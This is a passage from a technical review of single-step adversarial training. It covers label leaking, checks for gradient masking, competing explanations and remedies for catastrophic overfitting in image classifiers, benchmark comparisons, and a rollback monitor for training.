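This is an inference from how the gradient is computed, not an experimental result. Work on split learning, in which two parties each hold part of a model and exchange activations and gradients, supports it indirectly. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes several established ways to reconstruct labels from such gradients. In *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024), the gradients of a sentiment classifier formed clusters that matched the labels. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) found that gradients nearly tripled the number of documents an attacker could reconstruct exactly, but barely changed the share of tokens recovered. However, these attackers had the whole gradient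 and a purpose-built method, whereas a language model would have to learn the decoding during training, from a small perturbation that mixes signals about many later tokens.

Using predicted tokens as targets would not fully prevent the leak. The gradient at token i also passes through later positions, whose inputs under teacher forcing are the true tokens. Virtual adversarial training needs no labels, but it has the same weakness because it still runs on the true text. Label leaking is therefore a weaker explanation for its advantage in machine translation. To exclude future information entirely, the program would have to compute each token's perturbation using only a predicted target and the text up to that token.

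A direct test would apply Kurakin and colleagues' definition of label leaking to text. After FGSM training, one would compute two perturbations of the same prefix at the same ε, one from the true continuation and one from a different plausible one, and measure the loss on the true next token under each. Normally, the perturbation computed from the true continuation should raise this loss more. If it consistently gives a lower loss, and an ordinarily trained model doesn't show the same pattern, the future tokens are leaking.

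Such a leak would distort the adversarial loss but not perplexity on clean text, because computing that perplexity involves no perturbation. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes a worse fault, an implementation error that lets future tokens reach earlier positions. Training loss and validation perplexity both improve, and the problem appears only when the model generates text freely.

The presence of a perturbation can also reveal the target response. In continuous adversarial training for chat models (CAT), every perturbed request has a refusal as its target, while ordinary requests are unperturbed. A model could learn to refuse whenever it detects a perturbation. The drop in successful text attacks suggests that the model learns more than this. Perturbing some ordinary requests while keeping their normal answers would remove the shortcut.

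### How to check a generative or sequence model

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine published defences relied on masked gradients, and they list the warning signs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a longer checklist. Both are mainly about classifiers, but the checks also apply to generative and sequence models with some changes.

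1. Compare the loss after one step with the loss after many steps, on the same held-out inputs and at the same ε. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), the gap at 8/255 was large for an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network and small for a PGD-trained one. An ordinary model of the same design is a useful control, since one step reached only 19% of the multi-step loss even on an ordinary Inception v3. The comparison is worth repeating throughout training, because robustness can collapse suddenly.

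2. Make sure that the multi-step attack works. If one step does more damage than many, the longer search is probably stuck, and it needs random starts or more steps. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) offers six measures for detecting such failures automatically. Dropout should be off, and both attacks on an autoencoder or diffusion model should use the same random draws. If the model is also random in normal use, the attack should average its gradient over many draws.

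3. Transfer perturbations from a separately trained model. Images and audio allow this directly. Embeddings don't, because two language models trained from scratch assign unrelated vectors to the same word. The models must share an embedding table, or the test must transfer altered text instead.

4. Try a search that uses no gradients. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within ε, which is affordable for a small model but not for a large one. Random search is weak in high dimensions, so its failure means little. If it succeeds where the gradient attack fails, the gradient is misleading.

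5. Vary ε, both below and above the training value. Damage should grow with ε, and a large enough perturbation should defeat any model. Kurakin and colleagues found that training at one fixed ε gave robustness only at that size, so they drew ε at random for each image. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that transferred perturbations fooled a network trained at ε = 0.15 up to 71.25% of the time, but were ineffective against one trained at 0.3.

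6. Judge what the model generates. For a speech recogniser, this means the word error rate of transcripts decoded without teacher forcing. For a GAN, it means the quality and variety of the generator's images, since a discriminator can resist FGSM without teaching the generator anything useful. A diffusion model needs complete sampling runs, and a language model should write freely from prompts with real word changes.

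## Catastrophic overfitting and its explanations

FGSM training can go well for many epochs before the model loses its robustness to multi-step attacks almost at once. Wong and colleagues identified this failure and named it catastrophic overfitting. Within one or a few epochs, accuracy against PGD falls to about zero and accuracy against FGSM jumps, while clean accuracy stays high or even rises. The model now shows gradient masking, although it resisted PGD fairly well shortly before. All the experiments in this section used image classifiers.

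*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such run, in which a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, FGSM was almost as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy on FGSM test images jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy on PGD images fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Wong and colleagues trained a similar network that finished with 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% against PGD.

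Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of run and saved the weights every 25 to 100 batches. The collapse took about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy against ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions had begun to fall 200 to 300 batches earlier, going from 0.79 to 0.32. About 16% of the images that had resisted PGD failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and the network had tended to classify these by a small margin.

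Under Pan's definition, a collapse occurs when PGD accuracy on validation images drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. These thresholds suit CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but a model that starts with less than 30% PGD accuracy can never meet them.

### Three kinds of overfitting

| Failure | On training images | On new images | Speed |
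|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | Clean accuracy keeps rising | Clean accuracy stalls or falls | Gradual |
| Robust overfitting | PGD accuracy keeps rising | PGD accuracy falls | Gradual |
| Catastrophic overfitting | FGSM accuracy jumps, PGD accuracy collapses | FGSM accuracy jumps, PGD accuracy collapses | An epoch or a few |

In ordinary and robust overfitting, the model does better on its training images than on new ones. Robust overfitting occurs even when training uses a multi-step attack. Catastrophic overfitting affects training and test images alike, so *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training data.

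Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one FGSM network for up to 200 epochs with a regulariser that prevented catastrophic overfitting. Its robustness on test images still fell slightly when training continued beyond 30 epochs.

### How a single step misses the danger

Suppose that moving an input a distance δ along the FGSM direction changes the loss by 10δ − 20δ², and that ε is 0.5. The slope at the clean input is 10, so the linear approximation predicts that the full step raises the loss by 5, but the actual change is 5 − 5 = 0. Halfway along, at δ = 0.25, the loss is 1.25 higher than at the clean input. FGSM training computes the loss only at the end point, so the training loss doesn't include this increase. PGD with steps of 0.1 would move to 0.3 and then alternate between 0.2 and 0.3, where the loss is 1.2 higher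 than at the clean input.

In the earlier example of gradient masking, the gradient at the clean input pointed the wrong way, and even small steps failed. In this example, the gradient points the right way but the full step overshoots. This second case fits catastrophic overfitting better, because PGD easily fools the collapsed network.

More generally, let the change in loss be aδ − bδ², which is 0.5a − 0.25b at δ = 0.5. A weight update can lower this value by reducing the slope a, which makes the model more robust, or by increasing the bend b, which may still leave the loss high at smaller δ. When b = 2a, the change at δ = 0.5 is zero for any slope. FGSM training therefore can't distinguish 10δ − 20δ² from 40δ − 80δ², although the second rises to 5 at δ = 0.25.

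Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found this shape in real networks by plotting the classes assigned to points around an image. After an FGSM-trained network collapsed, a new decision boundary appeared along the perturbation, and a short FGSM step was a stronger attack than the full one. They also describe work by Kim, Lee and Lee, who call this effect decision boundary distortion. In that work, PGD perturbations shrank and input gradients grew during the collapse, as one would expect if slope and bend increase together.

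Several competing accounts try to explain why the weights move towards such a bend.

### Too little variety in the perturbations

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM perturbations were too uniform. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, so a network might learn to resist only those changes. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, many of the harmful changes were smaller than ε, whereas changes against a robust network tended to be close to ±ε. A random start introduces intermediate values, and it prevented collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs at ε = 8/255 unless the gradient step was too large.

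Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training with ten-step PGD but forcing every component of the perturbation to +ε or −ε before the weight update. The network's accuracy against PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% after ordinary PGD training and 0.0% after FGSM training. Perturbations at the extremes are therefore sufficient for robust training if the search finds the right ones.

They proposed that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. If a step of size α follows the random start and the program clips the result to ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

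√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With a random start and α = 1.25ε, the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, the root-mean-square perturbation per coordinate is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 instead of 8/255. When both methods used early stopping, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, practically the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

The length of the perturbations can't fully explain catastrophic overfitting. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but lengthened the perturbations by leaving out the final clipping. Accuracy against PGD rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and training did not collapse at values of ε up to 11/255.

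*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it lets the model recover from collapse. In its experiments, training with a random start collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches, while training without one still produced a robust model if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. Recovery may explain how some runs survive a collapse, but it doesn't explain what causes the collapse.

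### Misaligned gradients

An FGSM step is the best possible perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within ε of the input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close a network comes to this with gradient alignment, the average over images of

cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

where η is random noise with entries between −ε and ε. A value of 1 means that the gradients at the clean and noisy images point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. In the run described above, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse.

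They also produced catastrophic overfitting in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, trained at ε = 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. Catastrophic overfitting therefore doesn't require a deep network or many weights.

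The filter disrupts the gradient through its rectified linear units, which output zero unless their input is positive. Only active units contribute to the gradient. On a clean image, most of the edge detector's units were inactive, but slight noise activated nearly half of them. For example, if 2 of a filter's 100 equally weighted units are active on the clean image, and those 2 plus 48 others are active on the noisy one, the cosine between the two gradients is 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2.

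This account also explains why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a wide one-layer network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, and measured 0.85 in a ResNet-18 at the start of training.

Their regulariser, which keeps gradients aligned, prevented the collapse in their experiments, so nonlinearity seems to be necessary for it. But misaligned gradients and a failing FGSM step are nearly the same thing, so a change in both at once doesn't show what caused either. They couldn't trace the nonlinearity to particular filters in deep networks. One ImageNet result reversed the CIFAR-10 pattern. At ε = 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. They had too little computing power to repeat the comparison with several seeds, so the difference may be due to chance.

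### Examples whose loss falls after the step

If the bend in the one-dimensional example increases from 20 to 30, the loss at the end point falls by 2.5, so the attack makes the input easier for the model. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call such inputs abnormal and connect them to the collapse.

Abnormal examples could plausibly make the collapse self-reinforcing. They are easier than the clean images, so training on them does little for robustness. As more inputs become abnormal, fewer examples in each batch counteract the bend, and it can spread to other inputs. Pan's observation that images failed in stages, starting with those closest to a decision boundary, is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

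Abnormality is mostly local nonlinearity measured at the end of the step, so the two accounts are hard to separate. Counting abnormal examples understates the problem, because an input whose loss stays the same isn't counted as abnormal but is no more useful for adversarial training than a clean image. Penalising abnormal examples is also unreliable. Pan reports that one method of this kind reached 47.4% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but averaged 8.7% on Tiny ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points between runs.

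Training can also collapse without this kind of bend. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained networks with one step of DeepFool, an attack that uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary and moves only that far. This training also collapsed, but the perturbations became too short to be effective, and no new boundary appeared along them.

DeepFool's step formula suggests how this could happen. The L∞ step is the classification margin divided by the L1 norm of the margin's gradient. If the margin is 2 and the norm rises from 40 to 160, the step shrinks from 0.05 to 0.0125. Training can therefore weaken DeepFool by making the margin steeper at the clean input, whether or not the network becomes more robust. The form of the collapse depends on the training attack's weakness.

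### Fragile features as a shortcut

In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) altered the training data to try to find out why the loss becomes curved. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own faint pattern and added it to every image of that class, changing each pixel value by +β or −β. The pattern predicts the class perfectly, but an attack can erase it if β is no larger than ε.

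Without the patterns, FGSM training at ε = 4/255 and 6/255 didn't collapse. Patterns much weaker than ε made little difference, and patterns much stronger than ε let the network classify images robustly from the pattern alone. When the pattern strength β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

A closer test of one case, with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, used images without patterns and images with another class's pattern to find out what each network relied on. The ordinarily trained network used only the patterns, while the PGD-trained network combined them with the original image content. The FGSM-trained network also used both until training collapsed around epoch 8, after which it relied on the patterns alone.

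Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer a chain of causes from this. The pattern is easy to learn but not robust enough by itself, so the network has to combine it with image content, which makes the loss more curved. PGD training limits the curvature because its attack still works on a curved loss. FGSM training doesn't limit it, and eventually the loss is so curved that the attack stops working. The network then no longer needs the harder features and returns to the easy ones. At the end of training, the curvature of the FGSM-trained network was about 100 times that of the PGD-trained one.

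Their best evidence comes from a control experiment in which they removed every image component along the pattern directions before adding the patterns, so that the two no longer overlapped. FGSM training then didn't collapse at any combination of β and ε they had used before, and curvature stayed low. An easy, fragile feature therefore causes collapse only if it also interacts with the rest of the image.

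The collapse was also induced in other datasets, in a larger network and with L2 perturbations. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PGD failed to find harmful perturbations after the collapse, and only AutoAttack exposed the lack of robustness. High accuracy against PGD therefore doesn't always rule out catastrophic overfitting.

The evidence is weaker for unaltered images, because no one can list their fragile features. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images prevented the collapse at 8/255 and raised the FGSM-trained network's accuracy against PGD from 0.0% to 47.0%. At 16/255, the same treatment left accuracy at 0.0%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that features are probably the main cause across datasets, but natural images contain no pattern that always reveals the class. The experiments prove that fragile features can cause a collapse, but not that they usually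 do.

### The backdoor account

A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern that someone planted in the training data. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that a collapsed network works similarly, with one route through the network responding to the image and another to a weak, class-specific trigger in the FGSM perturbation. This is close to label leaking, and it would explain why the network handles FGSM images so well and other attacks so badly.

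One test for triggers added a loss term that pushes new FGSM sign patterns away from a running average of the patterns for the same class. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with a random start, the term raised final accuracy against ten-step PGD from 0.0% to 34.0%.

The printed formula can't explain this result because no gradient flows through the sign function, so the term would not affect the weights. The program presumably uses a smooth substitute. Without knowing which one, it is hard to tell whether the term removed triggers or only made the gradient more stable.

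Zhao and colleagues also tried treatments for backdoors on collapsed networks. An epoch of training on clean images could restore a network, but it tended to collapse again when adversarial training resumed. Collapsed networks contained some weights far from their layer's average, and penalising these outliers prevented the collapse. Both results fit the backdoor explanation, but a network with a highly curved loss and no trigger might respond to the same treatments.

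Some evidence conflicts with the idea that perturbations carry class triggers. If they did, perturbations from different classes should be easy to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues measured clear differences between classes in a stable network but almost complete overlap after the collapse. They argue in response that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues likewise found that FGSM perturbations turned into noise after the collapse and no longer resembled the added class patterns, even though the network now relied on those patterns.

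### The weight-drift account

Pan asks why training doesn't correct the collapse once it has begun. He compared the network's current weights, w, with their exponential moving average, w̄, which changes more slowly. The average kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% against PGD while the current weights collapsed. He then moved in a straight line from one to the other:

w(s) = w̄ + s(w − w̄)

At s = 0 the weights are the average, and at s = 1 they are the current weights. On the six paths that ended in collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy against PGD, while the FGSM training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so no gradient moves them back.

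This is a good explanation of why a collapse tends to last, but the evidence about how it starts is weaker. The weight average was almost certain to survive the collapse, because with Pan's settings it can move at most about 5% of the way to the new weights in 100 batches. Longer records are more informative. In four of the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from Pan and Yao's benchmark, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later, and in the other seven it didn't collapse. But on CIFAR-100 it collapsed in all nine runs for which the delay could be measured.

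Label smoothing may also partly explain the small change in training loss. Pan used a smoothing value of 0.4. If the program spreads that 0.4 evenly over the ten classes, the loss cannot fall below 1.44, so a real improvement looks small as a percentage. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a flat training loss.

Pan's theory assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, so averaging cancels most of it. He acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where a persistent bias also shifts the average. Yet he took his detailed measurements on networks trained this way. Something other than random drift must therefore be pushing their weights, and he doesn't identify it. The theory also rests on informal propositions and only a few seeds.

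### Where the accounts conflict

Several of these explanations can be true together. The need to combine fragile and robust features could increase the curvature, which misaligns the gradients and makes some examples abnormal. A flat training loss could then keep the weights where they are. Experiments have directly refuted only the variety hypothesis.

The explanations disagree on whether the collapse makes training easier. In the feature and backdoor accounts, the network finds an easier way to fit the perturbed images, so the training loss should fall. Pan describes a sideways movement that does not lower the loss. Repeating his measurements without label smoothing would help settle this.

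The accounts also differ on where the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a limited set of outlying weights forms the adversarial route. Pan took the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most and restored them to their values from before the collapse. Accuracy against PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. He concludes that the damage is spread across the network, unlike in the four-filter network, where one filter was responsible. This isn't quite a fair test of the backdoor account, because a tensor contains many ordinary weights as well as any outliers. Restoring only the outliers would be a better test.

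Pan's own results suggest that the movement isn't entirely random. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three of his runs, and images failed in a similar order in two independent runs, with a rank correlation of 0.48. But a shared learning-rate schedule could explain the timing, and the order may reflect that some images are harder than others.

One could distinguish between the explanations by saving a network a few hundred batches before it collapses and continuing training from that point in several ways. None of the papers makes the predictions below in this form, but they follow from the proposed mechanisms.

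| Test | Fragile features | Backdoor | Random weight drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with different batch orders | Weights move in similar directions | Similar triggers appear | Weights move in different directions |
| Continue with larger, less noisy batches | Collapse still occurs | Collapse still occurs | Collapse comes later or not at all |
| Continue on images without the suspected fragile features | Collapse doesn't occur | No clear prediction | Collapse still occurs |
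| After the collapse, add perturbations from images of cats to images of dogs | No consistent shift towards "cat" | More answers of "cat" | No consistent shift towards "cat" |

The last test is the easiest to run because it needs only a collapsed network and, as a control, random noise of the same size. The third test needs a control that removes an equal amount of other image content, since any large change to the data might delay the collapse.

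## Preventing catastrophic overfitting, and whether it occurs beyond classifiers

Most remedies for catastrophic overfitting change one part of FGSM training: the point at which the gradient is computed, the step size, or the training loss. Researchers have developed them almost entirely on small image classifiers with an L∞ limit of 8/255, which is the setting below unless noted otherwise.

Much of the evidence on where the remedies fail comes from *SORA*, which compares a new method with 11 earlier single-step methods on six datasets. Two of the datasets contain medical images, PathMNIST (colorectal tissue) and TissueMNIST (kidney cells). Most results are averages over three seeds.

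### Noise before the step

Wong and colleagues' random-start method adds uniform noise η between −ε and ε to each pixel value of an image x, takes the gradient at x + η, moves 10/255 along its sign, and clips the total change to ε. On CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet-18 trained this way stayed robust, with 47.2% accuracy against ten-step PGD. A closely related ResNet-18 averaged 16.0%, with a standard deviation of 22.0 points, because only some runs collapsed. A WideResNet-28-10 scored 0.1%, and a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 scored 0.0%.

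N-FGSM, the method from *Make Some Noise*, doubles the noise and drops the final clipping:

x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), with η uniform between −2ε and 2ε

N-FGSM still keeps pixels in their valid range, but it can now change a pixel value by up to 3ε. If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, the root-mean-square change is ε√(4/3 + 1), or 1.53ε, compared with 0.89ε for the random start. N-FGSM therefore prevents more collapses than the random start even though its perturbations are longer, which is hard to explain if random starts work mainly by shortening the step.

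On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM stayed robust at every training ε from 4/255 to 16/255, although clean accuracy at 16/255 was only 61.2%. On PathMNIST, it scored 18.8% against PGD and 1.9% against AutoAttack. Halving the gradient step raised the PGD score on PathMNIST to 37.1% but lowered the score on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. N-FGSM may therefore need several training runs to find a good setting for a new dataset, which would use up the time saved by single-step training.

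### Penalties in the training loss

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, adds λ(1 − a) to the training loss, where a is the gradient alignment defined earlier. Reducing this penalty requires differentiating through the input gradients, which takes much more computation than an ordinary backward pass. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025), a GradAlign run took 3.02 hours, compared with 0.86 for a random start and 2.34 for ten-step PGD. GradAlign also fails in some settings. *SORA* tried five values of λ from 0.2 to 1 on PathMNIST, and the best gave 8.7% accuracy against PGD.

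Lin, Yu and Liu penalise abnormal examples, whose loss is lower after the gradient step than before it. If n of the m examples in a batch are abnormal, their penalty with the recommended weights is

(n/m) · [ 1.5A + 0.15 · max(B − C, 0) ]

A is the average fall in loss on the abnormal examples. B and C are the average squared changes in the network's output scores on abnormal and normal examples, respectively. The usual version adds this penalty to N-FGSM and is identical to plain N-FGSM when a batch has no abnormal examples. On TissueMNIST with ε = 3/255, a PreActResNet-18 had the same scores with both methods to two decimal places.

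The penalty therefore helps only if it takes effect early enough. On PathMNIST, training with it gave 1.9% accuracy against AutoAttack, no better than N-FGSM alone. Other penalty weights raised accuracy against PGD to 32.6%, but six of the ten combinations tried produced a network that always chose the most common class, which gave 18.6% accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

You and Lee leave the attack alone and replace the loss on the perturbed input. If f(x) is the vector of output scores, or logits, their quadratic upper bound (QUB) loss is

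L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x)) · ∇_f L + ¼ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

The curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is at most ½, so this expression is never below the ordinary loss at x + δ. If a perturbation changes the logits from (2, 0) to (0, 1) and the first class is correct, the ordinary adversarial loss is 1.31, while the QUB loss is 0.13 + 0.36 + 1.25 = 1.74. The extra loss trains the network to change its logits less under perturbation.

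But the bound covers only the perturbation that the attack found, not the worst loss within ε, so QUB doesn't correct for a single step that misses more harmful perturbations. This may be why the results depend so much on the underlying method. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, QUB raised N-FGSM's accuracy against AutoAttack from 45.2% to 47.0%, and that of PGD training from 48.3% to 49.9%. For FGSM with a random start, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 43.3% to 38.5% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 71.1%. You and Lee suggest that QUB smooths the loss around uninformative perturbations. Catastrophic overfitting early in training could also explain the drop, because they keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy, which would then come from before the overfitting.

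They also tried shifting gradually from the QUB loss to the ordinary one. This usually reduced clean accuracy less, but it also improved robustness less. For N-FGSM, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.6%.

### Step sizes that adapt to the model

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* introduced ATAS, which gives each image its own step:

αᵢ = 2cε / (c + √vᵢ), with c = 0.01

Here vᵢ is a running average of the image's squared gradient norm. An image whose √vᵢ is 0.01 gets a step of ε, and one whose √vᵢ is 0.03 gets half that. The shorter steps preserve clean accuracy, which was 87.3% on CIFAR-10, but accuracy against PGD was only 41.9%. When training used an ε of 12/255, accuracy against PGD fell to 12.1% and varied widely between runs.

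SORA instead estimates how far the loss keeps rising along the step. Let g be the gradient after the random start, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a further step of size α. The ratio

r = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

compares the slope at the end of the step with the slope at its start. If the loss is quadratic along p, it peaks at a step of

α* = α / (1 − r)

In the earlier example, where the loss changes by 10δ − 20δ², the slope is 10 at δ = 0 and −10 at δ = 0.5. Their ratio is −1, so the formula gives 0.5/2 = 0.25, which is where the loss peaks.

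Computing the gradient g′ takes almost no extra computation because training already runs a backward pass on the perturbed image to update the weights. That pass comes too late to correct the current step, so SORA updates a running average of r and uses it for the next batch. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant 0.02, caps α* at 2ε, and draws each pixel value's step at random between 0 and α*. With these settings, SORA shortens its steps only when the average ratio falls below about 0.68.

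On CIFAR-10, SORA's step size almost never changed, so SORA acted as another way of adding noise, and its results were close to N-FGSM's. On PathMNIST, the step size changed throughout training. Removing the adaptive step there cut PGD accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random choice of step for each pixel value lowered it only to 45.4%. The paper attributes collapse partly to a lack of variety in step sizes, but this result suggests that the step's length matters much more.

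The table gives accuracy against AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | N-FGSM | SORA | Two-step PGD | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 44.0% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 46.2% |
| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 1.9% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 50.7% |
| TissueMNIST, PreActResNet-18, ε = 3/255 | 48.2% | 47.1% | 46.8% | 48.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 16.6% | 14.3% | not reported | not reported |

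*SORA* claims to match or beat the best fast methods in every setting. The last row contradicts this, although SORA's clean accuracy there was 6 points higher than N-FGSM's. SORA's large advantage on PathMNIST should also be discounted somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings on that dataset. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 19.9%. On TissueMNIST, where they did no tuning, SORA was slightly behind N-FGSM.

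Two-step PGD deserves more attention. It needs three forward and backward passes per batch, compared with two for FGSM, and it beat SORA by 5 points on PathMNIST.

### The FastAT benchmark

Pan and Yao's comparison, published in April 2026, shows most clearly how much robustness single-step training now loses. Their code applies label smoothing and weight averaging to every method, in addition to the shared training settings described earlier. The table gives results for the leading methods and the simpler remedies, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet.

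| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, minutes | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 | 21.4% | 16.3% | 2.3 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 | 24.9% | 18.8% | 2.3 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 | 25.4% | 17.9% | 10.0 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 30 | 26.2% | 18.7% | 2.8 |
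| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 | 26.3% | 19.6% | 3.1 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 | 26.6% | 19.9% | 3.2 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 | 14.4% | 10.2% | 4.3 |
| PGD | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7.9 |

FGSM-RS-CS adds a penalty that steadies the loss during training. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from earlier perturbations, LIET removes label information from training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

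LIET comes within 0.5 points of PGD's robustness on all three datasets and takes 33% to 40% as long. Its clean accuracy is lower, especially on CIFAR-100, where it scores 50.5% compared with PGD's 57.6%. FGSM-PGI has a better balance there, with 56.6% clean accuracy and nearly the same robustness, but on Tiny ImageNet FGSM-PGI needs 18.6 gigabytes of memory, four times as much as N-FGSM. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

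They conclude that single-step methods can match or exceed PGD training. However, the single-step methods all use weight averaging, and their lead is large only over the benchmark's PGD entry without it, which scores 44.3% on CIFAR-10. The PGD entry with weight averaging, shown in the table, is the fairer comparison, and the best single-step methods come close to it but don't clearly beat it. LIET's lead on Tiny ImageNet is 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs.

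The benchmark also hides collapses, because Pan and Yao's checkpoint rule can select a network saved before a collapse. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 under this rule, but 0.0% in *SORA*, which apparently tests the final network. The benchmark therefore measures each method combined with the checkpoint rule, rather than how often the method collapses. It doesn't include SORA or the QUB loss, so how they compare with LIET is unknown.

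### A monitor with a rollback

Anyone who trains with a single step can build the same protection into the loop:

```
after each epoch:
    a = accuracy against ten-step PGD on 250 fixed held-out images
    if a is more than 15 points below its recent average:
        restore the weights, optimiser state and weight average
            from a checkpoint saved at least one full epoch earlier
        train the next few hundred batches with PGD
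        resume with more noise or a shorter step
    else:
        save a checkpoint
```

These numbers are starting points. At 40% accuracy on 250 images, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a 15-point drop is unlikely to be chance. By the earlier unit counts, the test adds about 2% to the compute for an epoch of single-step training on CIFAR-10.

In Pan's detailed run, the attack directions began to diverge well before the collapse. The rollback goes further back because a checkpoint from shortly before the collapse may already be unstable. Restoring the weights and continuing with the same training could cause the same failure. The few batches of PGD are taken from *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, where they restored robustness after each collapse.

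SORA's gradients give an earlier warning with almost no extra computation. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the cosine between g and g′ began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy against FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. The ratio r may be an even better signal because it also falls when the slope shrinks without changing direction. In the example above, the slope at δ = 0.2 has dropped from 10 to 2, so r is 0.2 while the cosine is still 1. A sudden fall in either could trigger an immediate PGD test.

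Ten-step PGD can fail to reveal that a network is not robust. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, ELLE, a method that penalises nonlinearity, averaged 50.7% accuracy against ten-step PGD but 32.5% against AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. One of its three selected networks probably had almost no robustness. The final model therefore needs to be tested with a stronger attack than the one used to monitor training.

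### Evidence from text, speech, GANs and diffusion models

None of the text, speech, GAN and diffusion studies described earlier reports catastrophic overfitting. Most could not have detected it, because that requires testing a model trained on single-step attacks against a multi-step attack.

| Model and single-step training | Test of the trained model | Sign of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model on CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start (Briglia and colleagues) | PGD on images inside the sampler | Tested and not found |
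| GAN discriminator on MNIST, Direct Adversarial Training | Number of PGD steps needed to fool it | Tested and not found |
| BERT, L2 gradient step (Yang and colleagues) | Attacks that change words | Not found in text, not tested on embeddings |
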